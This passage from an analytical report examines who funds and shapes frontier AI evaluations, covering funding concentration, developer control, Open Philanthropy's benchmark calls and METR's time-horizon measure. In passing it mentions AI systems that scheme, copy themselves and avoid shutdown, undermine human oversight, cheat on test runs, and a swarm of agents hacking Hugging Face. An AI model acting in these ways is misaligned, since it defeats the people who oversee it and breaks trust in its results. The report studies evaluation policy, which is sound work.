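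In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies, with privileges like those of employees, though the developer still decides how much an evaluator sees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that this approach has potential, because most outside evaluators have never had access to a developer's live internal systems and so struggle to judge its safeguards. Kalkar and colleagues are warier. They report that tensions over publishing findings have already appeared, and fear that people will come to see evaluation as a service to developers.

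Developers also choose which results to promote. Leicht argues that an alarming result can work as an advertisement, because a model that can hack or scheme must be powerful. Developers can favour such tests when they grant access and write system cards. Findings about how often a model misbehaves attract less attention, since a headline reads much the same whether the figure is 1% or 50%. Evaluators who want publicity and continued access therefore have a reason to look for dramatic abilities. Capability evaluations could have become prominent this way under almost any funder.

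The same selection seems to have held back tests of social effects. A study listed by MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, found that developers' own reporting on social impact is sparse and, for bias and environmental impact, declining. Interviews suggested that companies give such disclosures low priority unless they help a product's adoption or satisfy a rule. Outside evaluators cover bias and harmful content more thoroughly, so suitable methods exist and are in use, but they have not become a standard part of releasing a model.

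*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* reports that most of the evaluations in public system cards are the developers' own, so a history of only outside grants leaves out most of the testing. Philanthropic and corporate influence also overlap. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, which accounted for most of the jump in Open Philanthropy's technical-safety giving that year, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*.

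Rivalry between developers is harder to fit into this account. Each company presumably prefers to be judged on the tests where its own models do best. When competitors report results on the same outside benchmark, something other than rivalry must explain it, perhaps a regulator, a common funder or the convenience of comparing scores.

Laws are also starting to limit developers' discretion. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes outside evaluation, and from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. But under the Illinois law, the developer hires the auditor and describes its own approach to outside assessment in a published framework. Kalkar and colleagues explain that California's law of September 2026 lets the state designate independent verifiers but does not require developers to use them. If legislators began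 to name the tests and choose the testers, and developers' methods then changed, developer control would be a much weaker explanation.

### Useful tests spread on their merits

Machine learning has long relied on a simple procedure in which researchers split their data in two, train models on one part by any means they like, and rank the models on the other. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, announcing the book *The Emerging Science of Benchmarks*, argues that benchmarks worked despite their flaws. It accepts most of the usual complaints about the procedure: researchers overfit to the tests, the data carry biases, and large companies have an advantage.

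Its best evidence concerns image recognition. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, appears in more than 15,000 papers. Popular models rank in largely the same order on it as on the much bigger ImageNet, even though it looks too crude to guide a whole field. Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could make it except in size, and trained the main models on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although their accuracies did not carry over between datasets.

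If evaluation generally worked like this, the choice of funder would matter much less. One foundation might have funded a test about frogs and another a test about furniture, and researchers would still have learned which model was better. They would then have good reason to settle on whichever test was cheap, could distinguish between models and allowed comparison with earlier results. Agreeing on one test would save effort, and a dominant funder could help researchers do so.

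A capability threshold, though, requires an absolute measure of ability as well as a ranking. A developer can't determine whether its model can break into a company's network just by learning that it is better than last year's model. Absolute scores failed to carry over between image datasets, so the argument that the choice of test hardly matters is much weaker for tests of dangerous abilities than for leaderboards.

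Rankings have become less dependable with language models, which are trained on huge collections of web pages. A worse model may win because its training data included more material resembling the test. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. It also warns that adding an irrelevant model to a benchmark that combines many tasks can change how the other models rank.

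Suppose such a benchmark adds up each model's places on five tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, so A leads with 7 points to B's 8. Then a weak third model enters. It comes last on the three tasks A won and finishes between B and A on the other two. A's total rises to 9 while B's stays at 8, so B takes first place although neither model has changed.

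Coordination can also narrow a field. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) used interviews and computational analysis to trace AI research's concentration on ever-larger deep-learning models to its embrace of benchmarking. They credit this approach with great achievements, but argue that it held back work on explaining models, preventing ethical harms and reducing energy use. A later paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, contrasts benchmarking with peer review and citation, which produce agreement slowly and across several values at once. Researchers agree faster with a shared test because it leaves out most of those values.

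Division of labour is another possible benefit of coordination. Brundage and colleagues note that Apollo Research focuses on deception, SecureBio on biological risks and Transluce on methods that examine a model's inner workings. A funder that sees the whole field can avoid paying three groups for the same work, but it can also leave a gap that nobody else notices.

If the merit account is right, a benchmark's popularity should follow its usefulness, even if some popular benchmarks are bad. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, argue that people often build benchmarks through arbitrary processes that fail to capture the tasks in question, and that the field then treats the benchmarks as true measures. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) makes a similar complaint about research on how people use AI, arguing that methods the field's leading figures don't practise struggle to spread "regardless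 of their epistemic merit".

The same paper says that research with human participants costs more. If evaluators avoid it mainly for that reason, the merit account can explain that second case, because low cost helps a test spread. If they still avoided it after a funder had covered the extra cost, prestige would be the better explanation.

Saturation is a cleaner test of whether a benchmark stays standard because it is useful. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, point out that regulators need stable measuring tools while benchmarks keep saturating. If researchers choose benchmarks for their usefulness, they should drop a saturated one unless it still answers some other question, such as whether a model has passed a fixed level of danger. If they keep it without such a reason, habit or rules must be keeping it in use.

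### Four questions on which they part

The accounts give different answers to four questions.

| Account | Is the money concentrated? | Did it choose the methods? | Do the methods outlast the money? | Were better methods kept out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early funders set the agenda | Yes, at the start | Yes, directly or by choosing people | Yes | Probably |
| Early funders supplied a public good | Yes, but less so as others join | Partly, where nobody else would pay | If later funders find them worth paying for | Mostly no; they lacked a payer |
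| Developers decide | Outside money may be, but it matters less than access | No, developers did | While they suit developers | Yes, where they would burden developers |
| Useful tests spread | Perhaps, and that can help coordination | No, users did | While they remain useful | Rarely for long |

Concentration is the easiest of these to measure, but it can't distinguish the agenda-setting account from the public-goods account, because funding would be concentrated in the early years under either one. The measurement also depends on which spending is counted. A foundation can supply most of the money for outside testing but very little of the total once developers' own testing is included.

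To show that funding determined the choice of method, it helps to know whether the funder asked for the method before anyone had built it, and whether groups without that funder's support arrived at the same one. A grant to an established benchmark may have helped it spread, but the funder didn't originate it. Checking whether the funder asked first misses any influence it had by choosing whom to back.

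The FTX collapse is weak evidence on whether evaluation methods outlast their funding. A large funder disappeared suddenly, but other philanthropists with similar concerns were still giving, so the community's survival doesn't show that it could have managed without any such funders. It would be better evidence if people who never had a grant from the early funders kept using a method when a good alternative was available.

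The question about better methods needs the most evidence. As with third-degree path dependence, a critic has to name a better method, but must also explain what kept it from becoming standard. A funder's refusal to pay for it would support the agenda-setting account, but a developer could have blocked the same method by denying access to its models. Some rejected methods will have been worse than the ones adopted, or too expensive for the information they produced.

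## How concentrated the funding of AI evaluation is

Funding for outside testing of AI models is concentrated. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), provides the broadest evidence. It maps every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and funders. Developers carried out about 353 of the 519 evaluations (68%) themselves. A small group of outside evaluators, which recur across developers, carried out the other 166 or so. Much of the money for this outside work came from a small set of philanthropies, companies and governments, and some evaluators took money from developers whose models they helped to test.

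These figures count evaluations, so a multiple-choice test that runs overnight counts the same as a laboratory study that takes biologists months. The developers' share of spending could therefore be far from 68%. The figures also leave out who built each test. When a developer's staff run Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that Coefficient Giving supported, the figures count the developer as the evaluator, even though philanthropy helped pay for the tasks.

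### Chance and disclosure

The ICML paper found that funding was significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce. When there are few grants, funding can look concentrated by chance. Suppose ten funders are equally likely to make each of twenty grants. An even split would give each funder two, but there is a 79% chance that at least one makes none. A researcher can test for this by simulating random allocation thousands of times and counting how often the result is at least as concentrated as the real one.

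Differences in budget alone are enough to make funding more concentrated than an even lottery would, since a foundation with ten times another's budget will normally support more evaluators. The result therefore makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether AI evaluation is more concentrated than other young fields.

The map also includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. Epoch AI revealed on December 20, 2024 that OpenAI had supported the FrontierMath benchmark, according to Feedbagel's *Epoch AI criticized for delayed disclosure of OpenAI funding for FrontierMath benchmark*. A map drawn a month earlier would have left out FrontierMath's main sponsor. Epoch AI now lists its work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI but not what they paid, and it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000.

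Funding is less concentrated than it looks if the hidden money comes from many small donors, and more concentrated if it comes mostly from the developers and foundations already known to be funders.

### Open Philanthropy's grants in 2024

Around the end of October 2024, Open Philanthropy's public database listed roughly $28 million in grants for technical AI safety that year. About $19 million, or 68%, went to evaluations and benchmarks. These figures are rough because the person who compiled them categorized most grants from their names alone.

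An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that the records were incomplete because two months of the year remained and some approved grants had not yet reached the website. The grantmaker also said that much of the year's technical safety money had gone to evaluation projects that answered a single call for proposals. According to the same count, Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants outside evaluation had fallen by about 80% since 2022, though the missing grants make that comparison unreliable.

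The two 68% figures match by coincidence. The one from the system cards is the share of evaluations that developers carried out themselves, and the one from the grant records is the share of one funder's technical safety money that went to evaluation. Neither is Open Philanthropy's share of all evaluation spending.

That share depends heavily on how people label grants. If the $19 million from the 2024 count replaced the $1.5 million that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* credits to Open Philanthropy, its share of that dataset's evaluation money would rise from under 2% to about 17%. Most of the difference probably comes from different decisions about which grants count as evaluation.

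### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use when they review mergers, measures concentration as a single number. It is the sum of the squares of each funder's share. If four funders supply 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the money, the index is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, which is about 2.4 in this example.

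Because the index squares each funder's share, large funders account for most of it, and a long list of donors is weak evidence of a broad funding base. If ten donors with 1% each replaced one of the 10% funders, there would be thirteen funders, but the index would fall only to 0.411, still equivalent to about 2.4 equal-sized funders.

Epoch AI publishes enough figures to calculate the index for the donations it receives. Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations that Epoch AI lists with sums, or 96%. Those donations came from eight donors, but the index is about 0.91, equivalent to 1.1 equal-sized funders. New donors have barely reduced this concentration. Coefficient Giving's share of each year's listed donations was 100% in 2022, about 99% in 2023, 98% in 2024 and 86% in 2025. It returned to 98% in 2026, mainly because of a $22.7 million grant that October.

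These figures cover gifts to the whole organisation, which also fund work other than evaluation, such as tracking data centres. They leave out commercial contracts. Including those would lower Coefficient Giving's share, but contracts and unlisted gifts would have to total more than $45 million to bring it below half.

METR's funding looks quite different. It received about $17 million of a $38 million Audacious Project commitment in 2024 that it shared with RAND, a policy research institute. It now names more than fifteen sources of support, including the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute, but not Coefficient Giving. METR doesn't publish the size of each gift on this list, so outsiders can't calculate its index. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking body that Skype co-founder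 Jaan Tallinn finances, have supported both METR and Epoch AI.

Differences between evaluators matter because there are so few of them. Brundage and colleagues describe a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. In a group that small, a single large grant can noticeably change how concentrated the funding is.

Including developers' own tests lowers a funder's share of the total, and the size of the drop depends on whether one counts tests or dollars. Suppose a foundation supplies 60% of the money for outside tests, and these make up 32% of all tests, as in the system cards. If every test cost the same, the foundation would fund about 19% of all testing (0.60 × 0.32). If developers instead spent nine dollars on their own tests for every dollar spent on outside ones, its share would be 6%. The 60% better indicates who can afford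 to check a developer's results, while the 6% is closer to the foundation's influence on everyday testing.

### Government, company and investor money

The clearest public figures come from Britain. The AI Security Institute's budget was £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year, and DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, planned to give it £60 million in each of the next four. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That equals two years of its planned budget. The money was part of a package of around £600 million, most of which will pay for things other than testing AI models, such as a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.

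Government money doesn't always replace private money. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes a $200,000 grant to the nonprofit Apart Research. The grant pays for a team to develop measures of how AI models manipulate people, which the European Union's AI Office needs in order to enforce its rules. The work is for the AI Office, but a philanthropy pays for it, so someone who sorted evaluation projects by client rather than by funder would count it as government activity.

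Companies can also give model credits, which let the recipient use their models without paying and probably cost the company less than their stated value. OpenAI and Anthropic will offer up to £200 million of these credits to the British biosecurity initiative, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The credits aren't for the AI Security Institute's tests, but a list of cash grants understates developers' role because it leaves out this kind of support.

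Kalkar and colleagues compare evaluators whom developers choose and pay to the credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis took fees from the banks whose securities they rated. One alternative they discuss is a compulsory fee that developers would pay into an independently managed common fund. Someone other than the developers would then choose the evaluators.

FrontierMath is the best-documented case of a developer paying for an outside benchmark, although Epoch AI does not say how much OpenAI paid. OpenAI owns the 300 questions it commissioned and can see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI can use this set to check whether a model does worse on questions that OpenAI could not have used in training. Only a large gap would be informative, because a model that solved 40% of the other 250 questions could score up to about 15 percentage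 points higher or lower on the 50 by chance.

Coefficient Giving paid $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath, a tiny part of its support for Epoch AI. The developer was therefore the main sponsor of Epoch AI's best-known benchmark, while a philanthropy paid for most of the organisation. A map of the benchmark's funding would look very different from a map of the evaluator's.

Laws will increase developers' spending on outside checks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that the annual audits Illinois will require from 2028 must test whether a developer complies with the law. Much of the added money may therefore go to firms that inspect procedures and documents, with little left for people who build new tests of what models can do.

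*A Genealogy of AI Safety* doesn't separate investors' spending on testing from the rest of the $268 million of venture capital it reports. Some commercial testing never appears as an investment in evaluation. Scale AI, for example, runs SEAL, a set of rankings that uses private questions on subjects such as coding and mathematics. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that companies running private benchmarks often sell access or consulting as well. Their customers then help pay for the tests, and some of those customers may be the developers in the rankings.

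### More funders, with more in common

The number of substantial funders is growing, but their budgets increasingly depend on the value of the same few AI companies, and many of these funders take advice from the same grantmaker.

By rough public estimates, Coefficient Giving gave $400 million of the roughly $550 million in AI safety philanthropy in 2025, and is projected to give about $1 billion of $1.8 billion in 2026. Its share would fall from 72% to 56% even though its spending would more than double. The Herfindahl index would fall from about 0.54 to 0.38, equivalent to a rise from 1.8 to 2.6 equal-sized funders. These estimates cover far more than evaluation, and they may count some money twice because one fund sometimes gives through another.

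Much of the expected growth comes from AI fortunes. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would mean giving away about $37 billion annually. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive Alexander Berger rounds this to $40 billion and compares it to four or five Gates Foundations. Fortune (2026) cites a Forbes estimate similar to Ransohoff's, of roughly $300 billion flowing into philanthropy over several years.

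Most of this money will go to other causes, but evaluation is cheap by comparison. One percent of the $37 billion would be $370 million a year, more than four times the AI Security Institute's planned annual budget before the October increase.

The existing philanthropic money is growing quickly too. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. By September 2026 it was on track to give $2 billion that year. In November 2025 it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems. When a swarm of AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood was one of two outside groups OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that such infrastructure clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

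*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) raises the concern that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on the valuations of the companies under scrutiny. Existing funders have some of the same exposure, since Good Ventures and Tallinn have both held investments in leading AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, whose 2026 giving to AI safety is roughly estimated at $250 million, owns a large stake in OpenAI.

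The Herfindahl index doesn't measure whether funders' budgets rise and fall together. Ten equal-sized funders have an index of 0.1 whether their wealth comes from ten industries or one. If their budgets are equally volatile and move independently, the variance of their average is a tenth of a single funder's. If every pair of budgets has a correlation of ρ, the variance is (1 + 9ρ)/10 of a single funder's. With ρ at 0.8, this is 0.82, so the ten funders provide about as much stability as 1.2 independent ones.

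Evaluation funding that rises and falls with the value of AI companies could arrive when people need testing most, because the companies may be worth most when their models are advancing fastest. But share prices can also collapse because of high interest rates or a lost lawsuit while the models keep improving. A fall could then reduce donors' gifts, investors' interest in testing firms and developers' own budgets for outside evaluation all at once. Tax-funded institutes are less exposed to such a fall, so the British commitments diversify funding more usefully than another donor with Anthropic shares would.

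Funders' decisions can also be correlated because they take advice from the same organization. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures' money in 2026 and was also advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. Suppose Good Ventures supplies 60% of the money in a field and four other donors supply 10% each. If two of those donors follow Coefficient Giving's advice, its staff effectively direct 80% of the money. The field then has the equivalent of 2.5 equal-sized funders when measured by who supplies the money, but only about 1.5 when measured by who decides where it goes.

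More money may strengthen the position of existing grantmakers, at least for a while. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that a shortage of grantmakers could delay much of the new spending by years. New donors who can't hire their own experts have good reason to rely on another funder's, and busy grantmakers can spend fastest by giving more to organisations they already know. Epoch AI's $22.7 million grant is consistent with this, but it is only one example.

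Evaluators can limit their own exposure by refusing some donations. METR refuses gifts made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction, which also excludes it from much of the new wealth. Less strict evaluators could grow faster on that money, and METR's share of outside testing would then shrink even if its budget held steady.

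## What the largest philanthropic funder asked for, and which tests were adopted

In November 2023 and February 2025, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) published detailed descriptions of the AI tests it wanted to fund. The most direct way to see how much its preferences mattered is to compare those descriptions with the tests that governments and developers later used.

### The call of November 2023

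Cotra, the grantmaker who led the first call, hoped to narrow a dispute (Cotra, 2023). Some experts thought AI systems would outperform professionals at almost everything within decades, while others expected a modest impact before the technology stalled. Existing benchmarks couldn't settle the matter because people who disagreed about AI's impact could still expect similar scores. In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, the most worried third of participants gave a median estimate of 7.5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the least worried third gave 0.01%. Yet both groups expected the best model of 2030 to score about 87% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and about 89% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

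A follow-up project found that the two sides did disagree about how likely testers were to conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The worried group's median forecast was 28.3% and the sceptics' was 1%.

Suppose an observer gives the worried view a 10% chance of being right, and treats each group's forecast as the probability of a positive finding if that group is right. A positive finding would raise the observer's 10% to about 76%, because it is 28.3 times as likely if the worried group is right as it is if the other group is. A negative finding would lower it only to about 7%. A score of 87% on MATH would leave it at 10%, since both groups predicted that score.

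Open Philanthropy therefore asked for tests of agents. Each project had to give a language model a goal and let it pursue that goal in an outside environment, typically with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It also had to report how at least one existing agent performed. Applicants had a better chance if their tasks came from real professions. One example was preparing a meal for four people, including a vegetarian, on a fixed budget. The agent would have to order ingredients online, hire a human cook and tell the cook what to do.

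Open Philanthropy wanted the hardest tasks to take a typical expert in a common, well-paid profession a few hours or more. It also wanted scores to rise gradually as models improved, so that people would have some warning before models mastered a benchmark. Testers could make scores more gradual by awarding partial credit, or by building up to a five-hour task through a series of shorter ones. To get such benchmarks, it was willing to accept tests that cost thousands of dollars to run, needed human judges or contained only ten or twenty tasks.

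It ruled out several kinds of project:

- tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, because it wanted to know how well agents perform when they don't refuse
- tests of values, ethics or fairness
- tests in which a model without tools simply answers questions
- work on better agents or on beneficial uses of AI
- trials, surveys and forecasts of AI's wider effects

Open Philanthropy covered the last of these in a separate call, *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs* (large language models), which invited randomised trials of productivity, opinion polls, interviews with companies and expert forecasts. Open Philanthropy warned applicants that rejection was more likely than under the benchmark call. It closed the impact call in May 2024 after granting $2 million, and the benchmark call two months later after granting $25 million. The imbalance may partly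 reflect the quality and cost of the proposals, but tests of fairness and refusal fell outside the stated aims of both calls.

### Harder tests and a narrower purpose in 2025

By February 2025, Open Philanthropy thought benchmarks were saturating too quickly. Its *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million. Open Philanthropy now wanted tasks that would challenge the world's best experts and take them days. It also began requiring relevance to a global catastrophe, which it defined as harm on an enormous scale, such as a threat to billions of lives. A continuous scale, one of three priorities in 2023, became an optional extra, as did compatibility with common software such as Inspect.

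Open Philanthropy particularly wanted to measure four kinds of ability: doing AI research, adapting quickly to hostile environments, undermining human oversight and hacking. It wanted a high score to be convincing evidence of danger. Earlier tests gave better evidence of safety than of danger, since a model that can't solve an easy hacking puzzle is unlikely to bring down a power grid, but a model that can solve it may also be harmless.

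The new call also offered money for work on how to interpret test results and how to give outside evaluators secure access to models. Four of its research questions came from the UK institute's published list of priorities. By 2025, a government tester was helping to set the philanthropy's agenda. The agenda-setting account doesn't predict this, because it emphasizes the first funders.

### Where the $25 million went

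The largest grant identified here went to FutureHouse, a nonprofit that wants to automate scientific research, according to Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*. Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark* records a grant for a project led by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to fund people who didn't share its worries about AI.

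| Recipient | Subject of the benchmark | Grant | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology research | $2,946,250 | Good Ventures |
| Stanford (Percy Liang) | Hacking | $2,937,000 | Good Ventures |
| New York University | Cyber operations | $2,077,350 | Good Ventures |
| University of Maryland | Cybersecurity | $1,721,079 | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Open Science | Evaluating, replicating and doing research | $1,700,000 | Good Ventures |
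| Stanford (Tatsunori Hashimoto) | Ideas for machine-learning research | $880,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Princeton (Arvind Narayanan) | AI research and development | $863,143 | Longterm Wiki |
| University of Illinois (Daniel Kang) | Hacking | $800,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon (Graham Neubig) | Web tasks in office and software jobs | $547,452 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cambridge | Data science | $517,693 | Open Philanthropy |
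| Straumli | Hacking | $400,000 | Open Philanthropy |

Princeton received another $1,045,620 for a software-engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan. These twelve grants come to about $16.4 million, roughly two thirds of the $25 million total. Five of them paid for tests of hacking or related skills and were worth $7.9 million, nearly a third of the total.

Open Philanthropy thanks both Liang and Hashimoto for commenting on a draft of the 2023 call. In a small field, the people best qualified to advise a funder are often also the best qualified to apply for its grants, so future grantees may have influenced the specification before responding to it.

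One critic objected to the Princeton and Carnegie Mellon grants because Narasimhan and Neubig also build agents, so the money might help make AI more capable. Open Philanthropy had considered the broader risk that hard benchmarks could speed up the development of dangerous AI, and judged that the benefits outweighed it.

### Cybench and LAB-Bench

According to Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, the UK and US government institutes used two benchmarks from the first call, Cybench and LAB-Bench, when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The tests took place less than a year after the FutureHouse grant.

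Cybench's capture-the-flag tasks require several steps, and the hardest take people days. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) contains 2,457 biology questions in eight broad categories, including extracting information needed for research. FutureHouse presented it as a way to measure progress towards its goal of automating science, while the governments used it to look for danger.

Developers also used the two benchmarks, which grew out of one philanthropy's request, in the system cards with which they justify releases. OpenAI turned multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols from LAB-Bench into open-ended ones for its o1 system card. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported results on Cybench and on parts of LAB-Bench.

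Neither benchmark fully matched the request. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call was for tests of agents working in an environment, but LAB-Bench is mostly a set of questions. In 2025, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that LAB-Bench didn't directly test whether a model could help with a biology project from start to finish, and that Cybench didn't directly test the discovery of "elite" zero-day vulnerabilities, which are serious flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Testers had already found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat human experts in two of the five LAB-Bench categories they compared.

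A computer can score both benchmarks, a practical advantage that Open Philanthropy had been willing to give up. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench* explains how anyone who uses Inspect can install and run the biology questions. Testers who have only a few weeks with an unreleased model will find this much easier than a test that requires hiring a cook and judging a dinner. Testers may have had a new biology benchmark only because Open Philanthropy paid for it, but ease of use probably influenced which benchmarks they ran.

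### Methods that came before the money

The idea of testing agents on hard, realistic tasks predated Open Philanthropy's call. Open Philanthropy listed five existing projects as examples of eligible work, including WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites, and a set of tasks from METR. It also listed tests from Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which sets out the company's capability thresholds. For these tests, Anthropic planned to use tasks that would take an expert roughly two to eight hours. Open Philanthropy asked applicants for tasks at least as consequential as METR's and Anthropic's.

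METR had published a common format for tasks that test agents, and the UK institute was using it. So even if the funder had never issued the 2023 call, there would still have been tests of agents, a practice of measuring difficulty in hours of expert work, and a government interested in both.

Open Philanthropy had personal ties to some of the people who had developed these methods. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded and used to run. Christiano is married to Cotra, which Open Philanthropy disclosed in a footnote to the call. It added that he no longer worked at either organisation. Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, commented on the draft. Cotra has since joined METR's technical staff.

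None of the twelve grants went to METR. The connection between Open Philanthropy and METR makes the funder's influence harder to isolate, though it doesn't show that the funder chose badly. Ideas could pass between the two organizations in conversation, so a method could reflect Open Philanthropy's thinking without a grant, and METR's thinking could have shaped the funder's request.

Open Philanthropy had already given general support in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, which then included the team that later became METR. This money could have supported the method's development even if Open Philanthropy never asked for it.

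Many grantees were already doing similar work when they applied. Neubig had helped build WebArena. Narasimhan had helped build SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. It came out in October 2023, a month before the call. This fits Myers's finding that a funder gets more for its money by choosing scientists who already work on a topic than by paying others to switch.

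SWE-bench also spread without this money. Developers widely reported scores on it, and OpenAI published a cleaned-up version in 2024. Epoch AI's FrontierMath, which OpenAI commissioned, is another example. Open Philanthropy cited it in 2025 as a suitably difficult test. Leading models scored under 2% when Epoch released it, but OpenAI soon reported 25% for its o3 model.

Cybench's timing is harder to interpret. Stanford published it in August 2024, only a month after the recorded award date, so much of the work must have come before the award. The researchers might have built it anyway, but the call had opened nine months before publication, so they might have started because they expected to be paid. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* describes a simpler case, in which the funder improved a test rather than choosing one. It gave $37,000 in March 2025 to measure how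 experts performed on a virology test that SecureBio had developed.

Money from the call was not enough to make a benchmark standard. Five teams received grants for hacking or cybersecurity tests under nearly identical requirements, but Stanford's Cybench is the only one that Open Philanthropy named in its 2025 call as part of the institutes' tests. New York University's grant was about 70% the size of Stanford's. The comparison is a little unfair to the other teams, because some had two-year grants and more benchmarks were on the way. Testers had also used some funded tasks privately. Still, if the grant alone had determined adoption, the five would have had similar prospects.

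Open Philanthropy kept supporting at least one of the other teams. Kang received another $265,000 in April 2025, under the same programme as the first grant (Good Ventures, *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*). Follow-on grants like this can keep an early grantee in the field, although this one may simply reflect good work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, resembles what Open Philanthropy requested in 2023, but METR has a different set of major funders. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. It is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that an AI agent has a given chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the agent's speed, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

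METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one expert needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and uses estimates. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

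METR next fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at two hours and k at 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore only 30 minutes.

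Where the curve gives a model a 50% chance of success, its success rate can still vary widely between tasks of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks 90 minutes to three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Measuring tasks by how long they take humans gives the continuous scale Open Philanthropy wanted and makes the tasks easier to replace. A score of 60% on one benchmark is hard to compare with a score on a more difficult one, but METR can add longer tasks and keep reporting results in hours. This helped METR keep using the measure after models saturated its first set of tasks.

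### Who paid for it, and how it spread

METR announced its grant from the Audacious Project in October 2024, five months before it published the time horizon, and said the money would help it develop tests of autonomous agents. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR doesn't list Open Philanthropy among its supporters, though it says it has many others it doesn't name.

METR was once open to gifts from employees of AI companies. After the Audacious grant, Barnes wrote that it would consider them if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding.

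So a method close to the one Open Philanthropy had described became prominent, though most of its visible support came from elsewhere. That counts against the idea that the method needed this one funder. It is weaker evidence against the importance of philanthropy in general, because METR still depended on donors, and several of the people involved had been in contact with Open Philanthropy since before the 2023 call.

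The time horizon spread mainly through a chart that plots it against each model's release date. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on AI's abilities and risks. Fox also describes how other experts use the chart in forecasts. Anyone can cite it without running a test, so it could become a standard reference faster than a benchmark that each developer has to set up.

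METR's tests also became part of some release decisions, where developers mattered more than donors. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a pre-release assessment of GPT-5 in which OpenAI answered a checklist that helped METR judge whether the results were misleading. When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided a version without safeguards and access to the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary.

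### The time horizon in 2026

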